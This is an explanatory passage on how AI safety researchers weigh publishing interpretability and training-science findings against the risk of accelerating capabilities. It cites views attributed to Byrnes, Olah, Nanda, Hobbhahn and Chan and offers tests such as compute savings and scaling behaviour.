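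Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, replied there that many of these drawbacks are real but that none justifies a general rule. He publishes some of his ideas and withholds others, depending on the benefits and drawbacks of each. He finds this stressful and never knows whether he has decided correctly, but he thinks it is far better than always publishing or always withholding.

Byrnes thinks one kind of case is clear. When an idea is important if true, and anyone who builds human-level AI will have to discover it, he would keep it to himself until someone else publishes it, and then discuss its consequences freely. But secrecy delays AI only until someone else finds the idea, and safety researchers have to wait just as long to use it. The policy therefore works best for an idea that safety researchers don't need yet. If they could use it immediately to test present models, waiting might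 do more harm than good.

### Which findings deserve a second look

Anthropic also decides case by case. Chris Olah, a co-founder who leads its interpretability research, explained that the company doesn't consider any research area automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases. A small group doesn't have time for a long review of every result, so it needs a way to recognise the few that might need one.

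One useful test is whether a lab could use the result to save compute in large training runs. Even a 1% saving can speed up progress by up to a day and a half. The result deserves particular care if its advantage holds or grows as models get larger, or if it helps small experiments predict the results of large ones better. A result that an engineer can try by changing one line of code will also spread faster than one that requires new software.

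Nanda suggests asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of networks. Hobbhahn and Chan expect the greatest risk from fundamental insights that could change how people design or train networks. They worry less about methods that only detect what a trained network represents, and very little about further evidence for an earlier finding, such as the discovery of another circuit.

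The group should also consider who needs the result for safety work. Most of the direct benefit usually goes to a few researchers working on similar problems. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest sending a risky draft to a few trusted people before deciding whether to publish it more widely. This makes the most sense when no one else is close to the same finding. If several labs probably have it already, sharing the draft privately gains little time, and publication may mainly help safety researchers who don't work at those labs.

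A vague possibility of misuse isn't enough reason to withhold research. One commenter drew a comparison to nuclear physics, where it made sense to withhold specific results that could help someone build a bomb, but withholding physics in general would have achieved almost nothing. In training science, a reliable way to measure which data taught a large model mathematics would deserve more thought before publication, while an account of how a tiny network learns to add numbers usually would not.
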